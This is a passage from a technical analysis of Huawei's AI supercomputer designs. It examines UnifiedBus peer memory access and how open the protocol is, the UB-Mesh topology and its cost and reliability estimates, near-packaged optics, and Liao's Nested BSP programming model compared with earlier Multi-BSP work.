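The advantage of load instructions soon disappears as transfers get larger. The 33-kilobyte block in the Llama example takes 512 loads of 64 bytes. At 500 nanoseconds each, they would take 256 microseconds if run one after another. To finish within 4 to 10 microseconds, the processor would have to keep between 26 and 64 loads in progress at once. Software would probably use a dedicated copying engine even for this small block. Loads and stores are better suited to flags, counters and other small items.

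### Equal devices and a central manager

In a conventional server, the CPU starts and supervises most transfers, and the other devices respond. Huawei calls this a master–slave arrangement and describes devices on UnifiedBus as peers. Liao describes a bus shared by CPUs, NPUs, memory, storage and network cards, where any of them can start or answer a transfer. An NPU could then read another server's memory without waiting for a CPU at either end.

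The word "peer" fits some of these devices only loosely. A memory pool doesn't start work itself, so calling it a peer mainly means that every processor can reach it directly. Storage seems less developed. Wei describes a research prototype of a solid-state drive that NPUs can address like memory, built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

UnifiedBus lets servers share resources they aren't using. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) describes software that lets one server borrow another's idle memory. The borrower can move rarely used data there, keep running when its own memory is full, or support a virtual machine with more than 3 terabytes of memory.

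But UnifiedBus still uses central management to decide which devices may borrow which resources. According to Xu and colleagues, a fabric manager assigns the addresses, works out which devices connect to which, and fills in the switches' forwarding tables, typically at start-up. Such managers generally monitor for failures too. Huawei's design adds a program that configures the interconnect and allocates computing resources, and another that manages the shared memory. The memory manager runs on several machines, which choose a leader automatically, so the service can keep running if one is lost.

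The devices are therefore equal when moving data, but a central manager still sets up the network. This doesn't undermine Liao's argument, which is mainly about traffic having to pass through a host. Once the tables are in place, data can travel directly between devices without the manager slowing each transfer.

Direct access brings a new risk because a load that never receives its answer can block the instructions behind it, whereas a processor can queue an RDMA request and do other work. At Hot Chips, Liao warned that an optical link that flickers for more than 100 milliseconds can make a chip fail. He put the rate at 3.9 flickers a day in a SuperPoD of 512 chips. If the rate grows in proportion to the number of chips, a full Atlas 950 would have about 62 a day, though it is unclear how many would last long enough to do harm. Huawei resends the data through another optical module, and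 Liao claimed that this, together with better modules, improves reliability a hundredfold. Loads and stores across a whole hall would hardly be practical without some protection of this kind.

### Does UnifiedBus really offer native load and store?

Liao writes that UnifiedBus provides "native load and store, with consistency handled in hardware". But Xu and colleagues, whose survey has two co-authors from Huawei, don't think public material establishes that the accelerators have ordinary instructions for loading from or storing to remote memory. They list UnifiedBus as offering bulk copies and synchronization, which separate communication engines carry out.

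The specification defines a load/store path. Li, who worked from the public text, takes the 64-byte remote load from section 8.3. Wei shows load/store in Huawei's protocol diagram, next to a separate set of operations called unified remote memory access (URMA). Huawei's verification software includes a formal model of load/store for finding deadlocks.

But a protocol can define a remote load without every chip having an instruction that uses it. Li writes about CPUs, whereas Xu and colleagues write about accelerators and explicitly exclude CPUs from that term. Both can be right, since a CPU may be able to read remote memory with an ordinary load while the calculating cores of an Ascend chip rely on a copying engine. Li writes that the Ascend 950 contains hardware for both the load/store path and the queued one, but that doesn't show which of the chip's cores can use the load/store path. Outsiders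 can't check because the design is closed.

Open software doesn't settle the matter either. *umdk*, a communication library for UnifiedBus, has operations that read, write or update remote memory. These library calls may start a copying engine or queue a job, so we can't infer from them which instructions an Ascend core has.

The second half of Liao's sentence also needs qualifying. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, and when several processors share memory, something has to stop them from using outdated copies. Hardware may well do much of this work, but programmers can't assume it does all of it. Huawei's software design keeps caches on different machines in agreement "with supporting software". Its service for caching large amounts of data, such as a model's key-value cache, offers only weak consistency, so a program may briefly read an old value.

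So Liao's claim holds for the protocol and is plausible for CPUs, but nobody has publicly shown it for the NPUs. Whether it holds for NPUs matters more to developers who want an NPU to fetch small pieces of data during a calculation than it does for training, where most of the traffic consists of large blocks.

### How open is the protocol?

Version 2.0 of the specification, from September 2025, runs to more than 500 pages, according to *a story of unified bus*. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* (2026) reported that an interim version, 2.0.1, followed on 30 May 2026. Xu and colleagues date version 2.1 to September 2026. Eric Xu said Huawei opened the protocol because he expects the whole industry to move in this direction, according to 中国经济网.

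Downloading the UnifiedBus specifications doesn't by itself give a company permission to build chips. CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* (2025) described the protocol as freely available to industry partners. Xu and colleagues more carefully write that anyone can download the specifications "under applicable licensing terms". They warn that publication doesn't imply unrestricted licensing, or that products from different companies will work together.

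The software design document has clearer terms. Huawei released it under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit. The licence expressly excludes patents and trademarks, and it does not cover the base specification. A company that wanted to put UnifiedBus into its own chip would need to know which of Huawei's patents it could use, and on what conditions.

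Huawei also has more control over UnifiedBus than the word "open" might suggest. Xu and colleagues say that a UnifiedBus community, initially led by Huawei, governs the standard. The name is also a Huawei trademark. The community may become more independent as others join, but for now a competitor that adopted UnifiedBus would depend on a standard closely tied to a rival.

Wei describes a public network simulator, a tool that checks protocol designs for errors, and laboratory hardware that academics can use remotely. The simulator leaves out the physical layer and the chips' internal workings, so it is better for studying routes and congestion than for predicting the exact latency of an Atlas 950.

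Outside Huawei, Li's project comes closest to a hardware implementation of UnifiedBus. It covers the transaction and transport layers and would use about 14 per cent of the logic on an Alveo U50, a commercial FPGA card. This suggests that other engineers can build substantial parts of the protocol from the published text, but Li's project is a research design, and its compatibility with Huawei's chips would need a separate test.

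No other company seems to have announced a commercial chip with UnifiedBus, and Huawei itself reported the production use that Xu and colleagues list. Eric Xu said that the most downloads of the specification came from Silicon Valley, according to 中国经济网. This suggests interest, but engineers have many reasons to read a competitor's specification, and most don't lead to a product.

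## How are thousands of chips wired together?

The simplest network gives every pair of chips its own cable. This works for small groups. Eight chips need 28 cables, and each chip needs seven ports. But n chips need n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 cables, so the number grows roughly with the square of n. The 8,192 chips of a full Atlas 950 would need about 33.6 million. Each chip would also have to split its 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth among 8,191 cables. Each cable would get about 0.24 gigabytes per second, roughly a thousandth of what tensor parallelism needed in the Llama example.

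Switches avoid this problem, because each chip then needs a cable only to the switch. But one switch can serve only as many chips as it has ports. A bigger network needs a second layer of switches, a design called a Clos network. To keep full bandwidth, each lower switch has to use half its ports to connect to the upper layer. Connecting the same chips then takes twice as many lower switches, plus an upper layer as large as the original one, so the number of switches triples. A tutorial on AI racks at Hot Chips (2025) gave the same threefold increase. Its example also needed 10,368 extra lanes (the single channels that make up a link), plus space, power and cooling for the added hardware.

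### A mesh of meshes

Huawei's alternative is UB-Mesh, which Liao and colleagues described in March 2025. They based the design on the traffic in an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters, where tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism (dividing a long text among chips) produced about 97 per cent of the traffic. Expert parallelism produced 1.5 per cent and data parallelism 1.3 per cent. Since the heaviest traffic usually stays within groups of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, UB-Mesh gives most of its bandwidth to short links and saves on long ones.

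| Level | NPUs | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 | Each NPU has a direct link to the other seven |
| Rack | 64 | Each NPU also has a direct link to its counterpart on each of the other seven boards |
| Pod | 1,024 | 16 racks form a four-by-four grid, and each rack has direct links to the six others in its row and column |
| Whole machine | 8,192 | Large switches connect the racks of eight pods |

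Each NPU in a rack connects directly to 14 others rather than to all 63, which reduces the number of links from 2,016 to 448. Any two NPUs in the rack are at most two links apart. Small, cheap switches in each rack handle the connections to CPUs and to other racks. By default, only 16 of an NPU's 72 lanes carry traffic leaving the rack. Xu and colleagues define the effective size of a scale-up network as the number of chips over which it can sustain the bandwidth and latency a job needs. By that definition, UB-Mesh has an effective size of 64 chips for the heaviest traffic and a much larger one for lighter traffic.

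The design therefore depends on the traffic staying local. The mixture-of-experts models in Huawei's tests had 16 and 32 experts, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256. In models with that many experts, expert traffic probably makes up a much larger share of the total, and it is far less local. UB-Mesh can split an expert transfer in two and send the halves by different routes. Liao's team expected this to work well for models with very many experts, but the paper's benchmarks don't include one.

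### Detours and spare chips

Each NPU contains a router, so it can forward data meant for others. If two NPUs in a rack have no direct link, data can travel between them by two routes of two links each, or by many longer ones. An ordinary network would use only the shortest routes, but UB-Mesh can use all of them, which spreads out heavy traffic and provides detours when a link fails. The sender can write the route into an eight-byte header, with up to six forwarding instructions for the routers along the way.

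Forwarding packets through so many routers risks deadlock, in which packets wait in a circle for buffer space that none of them can release. UB-Mesh prevents this by restricting which routes packets may combine and by giving each link two separate queues.

When a link breaks, routers in many networks relay the failure notice from neighbour to neighbour. UB-Mesh identifies in advance which machines rely on each link, so its routers can notify them directly and traffic moves to another route sooner.

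A broken chip is harder to replace when its neighbours are cabled directly to it. Each UB-Mesh rack therefore holds a spare 65th NPU, which the small switches connect to all the others and which sits idle until one of the other 64 fails. If NPU 3 fails, the spare takes over its work, and NPU 3's direct neighbours reach the spare through a switch. This adds a little delay, but the group keeps its full size, so one failure no longer leaves dozens of working chips idle.

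ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB-Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that Huawei extended the idea to whole racks. A spare rack replaces a failed one, which becomes the new spare after repair. When an optical link fails, the hardware first resends the data over another channel of the same module, and uses a different module only for more serious failures.

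### What Huawei built and what it simulated

Liao's team had made the main components, including the NPUs and both kinds of switch, and checked an in-house simulator against prototype hardware. The training results for large clusters come from that simulator. The costs and failure rates are Huawei's own estimates.

In the simulations, racks with the mesh trained models at 93.2 to 95.9 per cent of the speed of racks with a full Clos network. Replacing switches with a mesh between the racks slowed training much less. On a mixture-of-experts model, the slowdown was 0.73 per cent with only the shortest routes and 0.46 per cent with detours and borrowed switch capacity. Detours therefore seem to matter more for surviving failures than for ordinary speed. When Huawei simulated 64 times as many NPUs, up to about 64,000, performance per NPU stayed above 95 per cent of its original level.

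Huawei reports that UB-Mesh delivers 2.04 times as much performance per unit of lifetime cost as the full Clos network. It needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules, which reduces the network's share of the purchase cost from 67 to 20 per cent. The full Clos network is an expensive baseline, however, because it gives every chip full bandwidth to every other chip. Huawei also priced a compromise that keeps the same mesh inside each rack but uses switches between racks. This would cost only 1.18 times as much to buy as UB-Mesh, so most of the saving comes from the mesh inside the racks.

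Most of the estimated improvement in reliability comes from fewer optical cable failures. Huawei expected the Clos network for 8,192 NPUs to have 633 failures a year, 574 of them in optical cables. It expected UB-Mesh to have 89, nearly all in the small switches. The average time between network failures would rise from 13.8 hours to 98.5. If each repair took 75 minutes, the network would be available 98.8 per cent of the time instead of 91.6.

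That gap shrinks if repairs are faster. Huawei said its monitoring tools could cut repair time from 75 minutes to 13, which would raise UB-Mesh's availability to 99.78 per cent. The same repair time would raise the Clos network's availability to about 98.5 per cent, leaving a difference of just over one percentage point. These figures exclude NPU failures.

### How closely the Atlas 950 follows UB-Mesh

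The Atlas 950 has as many NPUs per cabinet and per full machine as UB-Mesh. Huawei's product page lists configurations of 64 or 1,024 NPUs, the sizes of one UB-Mesh rack and one pod.

UB-Mesh used copper between the racks of a pod, but Huawei's page describes the links between Atlas 950 cabinets as entirely optical. Five months after the UB-Mesh paper, Huawei presented a "real life example" with about 8,000 nodes at Hot Chips and labelled it Clos plus two-dimensional mesh. The Atlas 950's 32 communications cabinets also suggest that there are switches between the racks. The most likely design is therefore a copper mesh inside each cabinet, with optical links and switches between cabinets, much like the compromise that Huawei had priced, though no public wiring diagram seems to confirm this.

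The Atlas 950 also seems to give a larger share of its bandwidth to long links than UB-Mesh does by default. Eric Xu's figure of up to 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets is 40 per cent of an NPU's total, compared with 22 per cent for UB-Mesh, though the two figures may not count traffic in the same way. The larger share should help models with many experts.

If this reading is right, the Atlas 950 keeps most of UB-Mesh's estimated cost advantage over a full Clos network but less of its reliability advantage, because the Atlas 950 has far more optical links. That would explain the extra link protection described on Huawei's page. Links can keep running at lower speed after losing some lanes, and "2+2 optical path protection" presumably means two working paths with two in reserve.

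The mesh is also a big change from Huawei's previous machine, though both are called SuperPoDs. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, describes two levels of switches in CloudMatrix384, the cloud version of the 384-chip Atlas 900 A3. One level connects the eight NPUs in each server, and the other connects the servers. Buyers can therefore learn little from the earlier machine's sales about how well a mesh works in daily use.

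### One-hop reach

Where the network uses switches, Huawei wants data to pass through only one of them. In his 2026 paper, Liao says the number of chips this allows equals the number of ports on each switch times the number of ports on each chip.

If chips and switches have three ports each, one common arrangement connects every chip's first port to switch A, its second to switch B and its third to switch C. Because each switch has only three ports, the group can have at most three chips, with three routes between each pair.

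The same parts can connect seven chips. Seven switches join chips 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6, so every pair shares exactly one switch. Liao's rule gives nine chips instead of seven because it counts each chip once for every switch it connects to. The difference is negligible with large switches.

The wider reach leaves each pair of chips with one single-switch route instead of three, and a third of the bandwidth. Liao lists both longer reach and spare routes among the benefits of adding ports to a chip, but a port used for one contributes less to the other. In UALink, an open rival to UnifiedBus, extra ports add bandwidth between pairs without making the group larger. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) describes UALink groups of up to 1,024 chips, in which each port on a chip can reach one port on every other chip.

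UB-Mesh's large switches have 512 lanes, and each NPU has 16 lanes leaving the rack. Liao's rule therefore gives 512 × 16 = 8,192 NPUs, the number in a full Atlas 950. The match may be a coincidence, and Huawei has not said it wired the machine this way. If it did, two NPUs in different cabinets would share only one lane. That would suit the scattered traffic of expert parallelism, but not tensor parallelism between distant chips.

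Larger installations need more hops. Huawei plans to connect up to 512,000 chips by joining many Atlas 960s through two layers of switches in four parallel networks, according to 杨 (2026), *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*.

### From copper to light

Copper is the best material for short links, but electrical signals weaken quickly along it, especially at high speeds. Thicker wire reduces the loss, but thousands of thick cables won't fit in a rack. Another tutorial at Hot Chips (2025) compared the options at 200 gigabits per second per lane and recommended passive copper wherever possible, with optics only where necessary. The last column below applies its energy figures to a connection of 7.2 terabits (0.9 terabytes) per second.

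| Medium | Reach | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Power at 7.2 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | About 1 metre | About 5 | 36 watts |
| Active copper, with chips that restore the signal | Under 5 metres | About 23 | 166 watts |
| Co-packaged optics | 30 to 50 metres | 5 to 10 | 36 to 72 watts |

UB-Mesh needed active copper cables of about 10 metres between racks. The tutorial's limit for these cables is about 5 metres at 200 gigabits per second, so faster links would eventually have forced Huawei towards optics.

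An optical link usually has a pluggable module at the edge of the server. The signal first crosses the circuit board in copper, and in most modules a power-hungry signal processor then cleans it up. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion to light into the chip's own package. Near-packaged optics (NPO) puts it in a separate module next to the package. Eric Xu told journalists that NPO leaves about 5 centimetres of copper and CPO about 5 millimetres, according to 中国经济网.

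Liao puts the loss on a full electrical path at more than 20 decibels, so less than 1 per cent of the signal's power arrives. NPO cuts that loss by 9 to 11 decibels, so 8 to 13 times as much power arrives. CPO could cut it by only three more, which would double the power. On these figures, NPO achieves most of the reduction that CPO could, and Liao says it costs over 40 per cent less. Xu said "close to 40 per cent", and neither gave a breakdown. Xu also pointed out that a broken NPO module doesn't ruin the expensive AI chip next to it.

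Huawei's NPO module, Hi-ONE, has 36 channels of 200 gigabits per second each, for a total of 7.2 terabits per second. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* compares this with Broadcom's CPO module, which carries 6.4 terabits per second. Huawei's press release, as printed in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry’s First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026), gives the total in terabytes, which would be eight times too high.

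Hi-ONE is part of the Atlas 960. Huawei says that 5,500 Hi-ONE modules replace 48,000 pluggable modules of 800 gigabits per second, saving more than 550 kilowatts. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 pluggable modules, but 48,000 fits better because their total capacity is nearly the same as that of 5,500 Hi-ONEs. Huawei also claims that Hi-ONE uses about 66 per cent less power. Together, these figures imply about 17 watts for each pluggable module, which is realistic, and about 51 watts for each Hi-ONE, which is within the tutorial's range for CPO. The claimed saving is therefore believable.

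Some of the saving comes from moving the optics closer, and some from Hi-ONE's omission of the signal processor. Pluggable modules can omit the processor too. According to APNIC Blog's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025), such modules use 30 to 50 per cent less power than ordinary ones, and Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the network company Arista, considers them about as efficient as CPO. But without the processor, they handle the signal losses between the chip and the edge of the server poorly. NPO's shorter copper path reduces those losses.

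Reliability is harder to judge. ServeTheHome reported Huawei's statement that optical links have error rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, but the article gives no source for it. The Hot Chips comparison supports the general direction, ranking passive copper as the most reliable medium and active optical cables below electrical ones. Huawei claims a tenfold improvement for Hi-ONE. Much of that could come from the machine having almost nine times fewer modules, but each failure now affects nine times as much capacity. 杨 reports that the time between failures for the whole system only doubled.

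Hi-ONE's lasers are inside the module, whereas most competitors put them outside, where they stay cooler and technicians can replace them easily. Liao told journalists that one external laser feeding 32 channels needs 32 times the power, which causes trouble at the connections. He also acknowledged that small temperature changes affect optical parts, and the space beside an AI chip is hot. Only long use will show whether putting the lasers inside was a good choice. The press release called Huawei the first to mass-produce such a module, but Liao said mass production would start soon.

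The rest of the industry is moving in this direction more cautiously than Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, wrote that CPO products were ready for deployment only in 2025 and that pluggable modules remained the default because they are cheap and familiar. DIGITIMES's *CIOE 2026 reveals the harder race behind AI optical interconnects* (2026) found that pluggable modules still dominated a large Chinese optics fair in September, though NPO and CPO had become more visible. According to James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sees NPO as an interim step towards CPO, and analysts expect NPO to sell until the end of the decade. Xu, by contrast, expects NPO to remain the best choice for a long time. More than 40 companies support a standards project for a 12.8-terabit NPO module. Tu (2026), in *CPO nears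 mass production*, warns that both NPO and CPO still depend on precise alignment, manufacturing yield and ease of repair.

### Spreading out the racks

Optical links also let Huawei place racks further apart. Passive copper reaches only about a metre, so a manufacturer that relies on it has to pack as many chips as possible into one rack. Liao argues against this because of the heat: cooling a one-megawatt rack takes hundreds of square metres of heat-exchange surface, and a data centre with only a thousand such racks may cover a square kilometre. Liao also writes that floor space is cheap compared with the chips in a rack.

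An Atlas 950 compute cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts and stands on 0.84 square metres. If all 160 cabinets of a full machine are that size, they cover about 134 of its 1,000 square metres, and the rest is aisles and other space. A data centre with a gigawatt of computing would need 10,000 compute cabinets. At about 6 square metres each, including the space around them, they would take up 0.06 square kilometres, a small part of the square kilometre that Liao expects the whole site to need. So the argument holds for a new site on cheap land, but it is less convincing for a company that rents space in a city or wants to use an existing hall.

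Distance also adds a little delay and requires a lot of fibre. The 5,500 Hi-ONE modules in an Atlas 960 have 198,000 channels. Unless several channels share a fibre, each channel needs one fibre to send and another to receive. Technicians would then have to keep nearly 400,000 module connections clean and working.

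## What is the Peerium architecture?

Peerium is Huawei's general plan for machines like the SuperPoD, in which each chip has fast connections to a few neighbours and slower ones to thousands of more distant chips. Programmers of these machines have to decide which work must stay close together and which can spread out. Huawei lists Peerium's ingredients as unified memory addressing, peer interconnect and nested parallelism. UnifiedBus supplies the first two. The nested parallelism comes from Nested BSP, a way of organizing programs that Liao sets out in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*.

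Liao argues that a million processors could behave as a single computer if the program and the machine had the same structure of nested layers. The paper reports no experiments to test this idea, such as a comparison of the same program run with and without nesting.

### Valiant's model of a parallel machine

Valiant (1990) proposed BSP, or bulk synchronous parallel, as a "bridging model", a simple picture of a parallel computer that programmers and hardware designers could share. Ordinary computers already had one in the von Neumann design, in which a processor takes instructions and data from one memory and works through the instructions in order. Programmers who rely on that model can ignore most differences between computers. Valiant wanted the same convenience for machines with many processors.

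A BSP program runs as a series of supersteps, each with three parts:

1. Every processor calculates with data in its own memory.
2. The processors send each other the data they will need next.
3. They all wait at a barrier until everyone has finished and the data have arrived.

The barrier makes programs easier to get right, because a programmer can assume that everything from earlier supersteps is in place. It also makes their speed easier to predict:

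time for a superstep = slowest local work + data sent × cost per unit + barrier time

"Data sent" means the most that any one processor sends or receives. Suppose the slowest processor calculates for 100 microseconds, the most any processor sends or receives is 50,000 numbers at a nanosecond each, and the barrier takes 10 microseconds. The superstep then takes 100 + 50 + 10 = 160 microseconds. Even if most processors finish their calculations in 80 microseconds, they have to wait for the slowest.

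The formula has known weaknesses. *Thinking in Sync*, a 2016 essay by Bisseling and Yzelman, points out that heat, power management and error correction can slow a processor unpredictably, so equal shares of work no longer take equal time. Devraj and colleagues found the same kind of variation on Nvidia GPUs. BSP's first term can include the resulting delay, but only after someone has measured it.

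The formula also adds calculation time to communication time, although chips can often do both at once. If the two overlap perfectly, the total time is just the longer of them, and the formula overestimates it by at most a factor of two. Valiant was content with results that were right to within a small constant factor, but a factor of two matters much more to someone buying thousands of chips.

### Supersteps inside supersteps

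Classic BSP is flat, with one transfer time per unit of data and one barrier time for the whole machine. Liao objects that real machines have never been flat. Two cores in the same package can exchange data far faster than two racks at opposite ends of a hall.

In Nested BSP, the "local work" of each unit can itself be a smaller BSP program. The outermost superstep covers the whole system. Inside it, each large group of chips runs its own supersteps, smaller groups run theirs inside those, and so on down to the parts of one chip. Every level has its own bandwidth and barrier time. Liao describes this in words, but it is easy to write as a formula:

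time at one level = slowest group's inner time + data sent between groups × cost per unit at that level + barrier time at that level

A group's inner time is the sum of its own supersteps, each of which follows the same formula one level down.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time this can save. If a program needs 1,000 synchronizations, and all the chips in a hall take part in each one, at 10 microseconds each, the synchronizations take 10 milliseconds in total. If small groups can instead synchronize on their own in 1 microsecond, and the whole hall synchronizes only once at the end, the total is 1,000 × 1 + 10 = 1,010 microseconds, or about 1 millisecond.

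The tenfold saving depends on the groups rarely having to synchronize with each other. If one synchronization in ten still has to cross the hall, the total rises to 1.9 milliseconds. The saving also applies only to the time spent synchronizing. If the chips also calculate for 20 milliseconds, the whole job only falls from 30 milliseconds to 21.

Liao says a barrier across the thousands of chips in a full SuperPoD takes under 10 microseconds, but doesn't describe a test. The figure is plausible given Huawei's stated latency of 2.1 microseconds between cabinets. If every chip signals nine others in each round, a signal from any chip can reach 10,000 chips in four rounds, or 8.4 microseconds.

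Liao adds to the nesting the rule that units at each level must be peers, with no master that every transfer has to pass through. A master can become a bottleneck. Suppose 1,000 chips each have 1 megabyte of results to add up, over links of 100 gigabytes per second. A master would need about 10 milliseconds to receive all the results. If each chip instead adds up a different thousandth of the results and sends its share of the total to the others, it sends only about 2 megabytes, which takes 20 microseconds plus latency. Collective operations in today's AI software generally work this way, so for AI training the rule mostly confirms existing practice. It matters more for programs in which a CPU still has to start or approve each transfer.

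Liao also says that the benefits of the levels multiply, an idea the paper takes from a "τ scaling law" published in 2026. Each level shortens the time by spreading work over more units. But eight chips on a board, eight boards in a rack and 128 racks multiply to 8,192, the number of chips in the machine, so no program can run more than about 8,192 times faster on it than on one chip, however the levels are arranged. Losses also multiply, so if each of six levels works at 90 per cent efficiency, the whole machine works at 53 per cent.

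### Matching the program to the machine

The software half of Liao's design has six levels. Four are kinds of parallelism that split a model by examples, layers, experts or tables. The other two are context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips, and fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only some of the parameters and collects the rest shortly before it needs them.

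The hardware half has ten levels, from a processor core to a group of data centres. The table below shows the middle ones with Liao's approximate sizes. The travel times are for light in optical fibre. The last column shows one plausible arrangement, based on Liao's remarks about which kinds of work tolerate distance.

| Hardware level | Approximate size | Time for light to cross it | Work that could suit it |
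|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 10 millimetres | 0.05 nanoseconds | Pieces of one matrix multiplication |
| Board | 10 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | Tensor parallelism |
| Rack | 1 metre | 5 nanoseconds | Tensor and context parallelism |
| SuperPoD | 10 metres | 50 nanoseconds | Expert and fully sharded data parallelism |
| Data hall | 100 metres | 0.5 microseconds | Pipeline parallelism |
| Data centre | 1 kilometre | 5 microseconds | Data parallelism |

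Distance accounts for only 50 nanoseconds of the 2.1-microsecond delay between cabinets in a SuperPoD. This supports Liao's view that engineers can reduce the sudden loss of speed at the edge of a conventional server. Liao accepts that distant connections will always be slower but wants speed to fall gradually from level to level.

Liao writes that the two halves correspond "layer by layer" and must fit without a gap. But there are six software levels and ten hardware levels, so they can't correspond one to one. Liao adds that the software levels have no universal order, because the best order depends on the model. So a developer has to choose which hardware levels each kind of parallelism should cover, much as developers do now.

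Today they write these choices into configuration files by hand. They also use different tools at different levels, such as MPI, a standard for passing messages between computers, and OpenMP, a standard for sharing work among the cores inside a single computer. Liao complains that moving a piece of work to another level can mean rewriting it for another tool. Huawei's programming framework PyPTO is meant to let them describe all the levels in one program.

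But Liao says Nested BSP doesn't require new tools. A programmer can build the outer supersteps with MPI and the inner ones with OpenMP and ordinary chip software, so the same approach would work on a cluster of Nvidia GPUs. Huawei's hardware could shorten the inner supersteps or enlarge the fast groups, but the programming model alone gives buyers no reason to choose Ascend chips.

### Which programs fit

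Nesting helps only if a program has a suitable structure. Liao's test is whether, at every scale, a programmer can divide the problem into a few smaller problems of the same kind, with little communication between them compared with the work inside each. If so, the program can spread across the levels of the machine. It can't do so if every part constantly depends on every other part.

Multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers, is the main calculation in AI and one of Liao's strong cases. Each block of a matrix multiplication is itself a matrix multiplication, and larger blocks need less communication per operation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, including the result. Doubling the sides to 2,000 takes eight times as many operations but only four times as many numbers, so the chips do twice as much work for each number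 they move.

The three-dimensional Fourier transform gets a rating of partial. Scientists use this calculation to break data such as a pressure field into waves. The arithmetic splits neatly into smaller transforms, but the chips have to rearrange all the data between stages, so each chip sends data to every other chip. Dividing the job into more levels doesn't reduce the volume of this exchange. Liao recommends keeping the exchange among chips that are one network hop apart.

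Searching a scale-free graph, a network in which a few points have enormous numbers of connections, as celebrities do on social media, is a weak case. However the programmer divides the points, a large share of the connections will run between the parts. Liao advises fitting the whole problem into one SuperPoD and not spreading it further.

This last judgement is too strict if it means that such problems can't run on large clusters. Facebook used Giraph, which Bisseling and Yzelman cite as a success for ordinary BSP, to process graphs with at least a trillion connections. Facebook's jobs included ranking pages, where every point has work to do in every superstep, but tracing a path through a graph gives most processors much less to do at any one time. Liao's advice is better read as a warning that such problems run inefficiently on large clusters, and one large SuperPoD may well reduce that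 inefficiency.

Many programs mix several kinds of work. HPL, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers, solves a large set of equations. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, which nests well, but at each stage it also has to search a column of numbers for the best one to divide by. That search moves very little data but holds up everything else, so Liao would confine it to closely linked chips. The results are then sent to the rest of the machine, which happens less often and can tolerate longer distances. A nested model lets the programmer see which of these steps has to stay local, whereas a flat model treats communication the same way in all of them.

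Liao gives AI training and inference the highest rating, "very strong", and data parallelism supports this rating. The survey's plan for training Llama 3.1 405B uses 145 copies of the model on 128 chips each. Each copy's gradients total 810 gigabytes, or 6.3 gigabytes per chip. To sum them across the copies, each chip has to send about 12.6 gigabytes, which takes 0.13 seconds over a 100-gigabyte-per-second adapter. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per weight update, which is about 5 seconds of training at the plan's 60-day pace. The outermost exchange, between copies, therefore takes little time relative to training, even over a slow network.

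Mixture-of-experts models are harder to rate, because their experts exchange data in much the same all-to-all pattern for which Liao marks the Fourier transform down. They probably still deserve a better rating than the Fourier transform, since they do more calculation per exchange. But "very strong" fits models without experts better than the large open models that Huawei's customers are likely to run.

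The ratings are Liao's own judgements, and the test is very open to dispute. Liao says that whether a problem nests depends on the algorithm rather than the problem. To calculate the gravity between a million stars, for example, a simple program considers about 500 billion pairs. A better one treats each distant cluster of stars as a single object, which turns a flat calculation into a nested one. Liao concludes that when a problem seems to fit badly, usually nobody has found the right algorithm yet. That is encouraging for researchers, but it doesn't tell customers how well existing programs will run.

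### How new is Nested BSP?

Researchers including Valiant had published most of the theory by 2012. Valiant described a nested version of BSP, called Multi-BSP, at a conference in 2008 and more fully in a journal in 2011. A Multi-BSP computer consists either of ordinary processors or of several smaller Multi-BSP computers. According to the University of Utah's lecture notes *GPU*, each level has four parameters, which are the number of parts, bandwidth, barrier time and memory size (m). Liao's description of a level leaves out memory. In that respect, Valiant's model is better suited to AI, where each chip's limited memory is a main reason for using so many chips.

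The idea had appeared even earlier, in 1996, when de la Torre and Kruskal's *Submachine Locality in the Bulk Synchronous Setting* defined a BSP machine that divides into submachines, each with its own bandwidth and latency. In one version, every submachine is a smaller copy of the whole and divides again in the same way. The paper calculates the cost from the inside out, taking the slowest submachine and then adding the outer synchronization. For a program that computes running totals on a square grid of processors, the nested model's estimate of communication time has the right form, while the flat model's is too high by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of processors. With 1,024 processors, the flat model's estimate is about ten times too high, ignoring constant factors.

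Li and Hains (2012) published *SGL*, a programming language based on similar ideas, with a cost formula that allows for processors of different speeds. Their machine is a tree in which a master hands out work to the units below it and collects the results. Liao's design differs by forbidding masters, but nesting without masters wasn't new either, because the processors of a submachine in the 1996 model already exchange messages and synchronize among themselves.

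Liao's reference list includes Valiant's 1990 paper and an early one by Bill McColl, who helped develop BSP, but none of these nested models. People at Huawei certainly knew of them. McColl, who co-edited *Mathematics for Future Computing and Communication* with Liao, directed a Huawei laboratory in Zurich. Yzelman was a Huawei researcher when the 2016 essay explained Multi-BSP and suggested replacing the usual mixture of MPI, OpenMP and GPU software with BSP, which is close to Liao's argument. *DAG Scheduling in the BSP Model* (2023), also from Huawei in Zurich, cites both versions of Valiant's Multi-BSP paper. The omission may just be carelessness in a preprint, but it makes Nested BSP look more original than it is.

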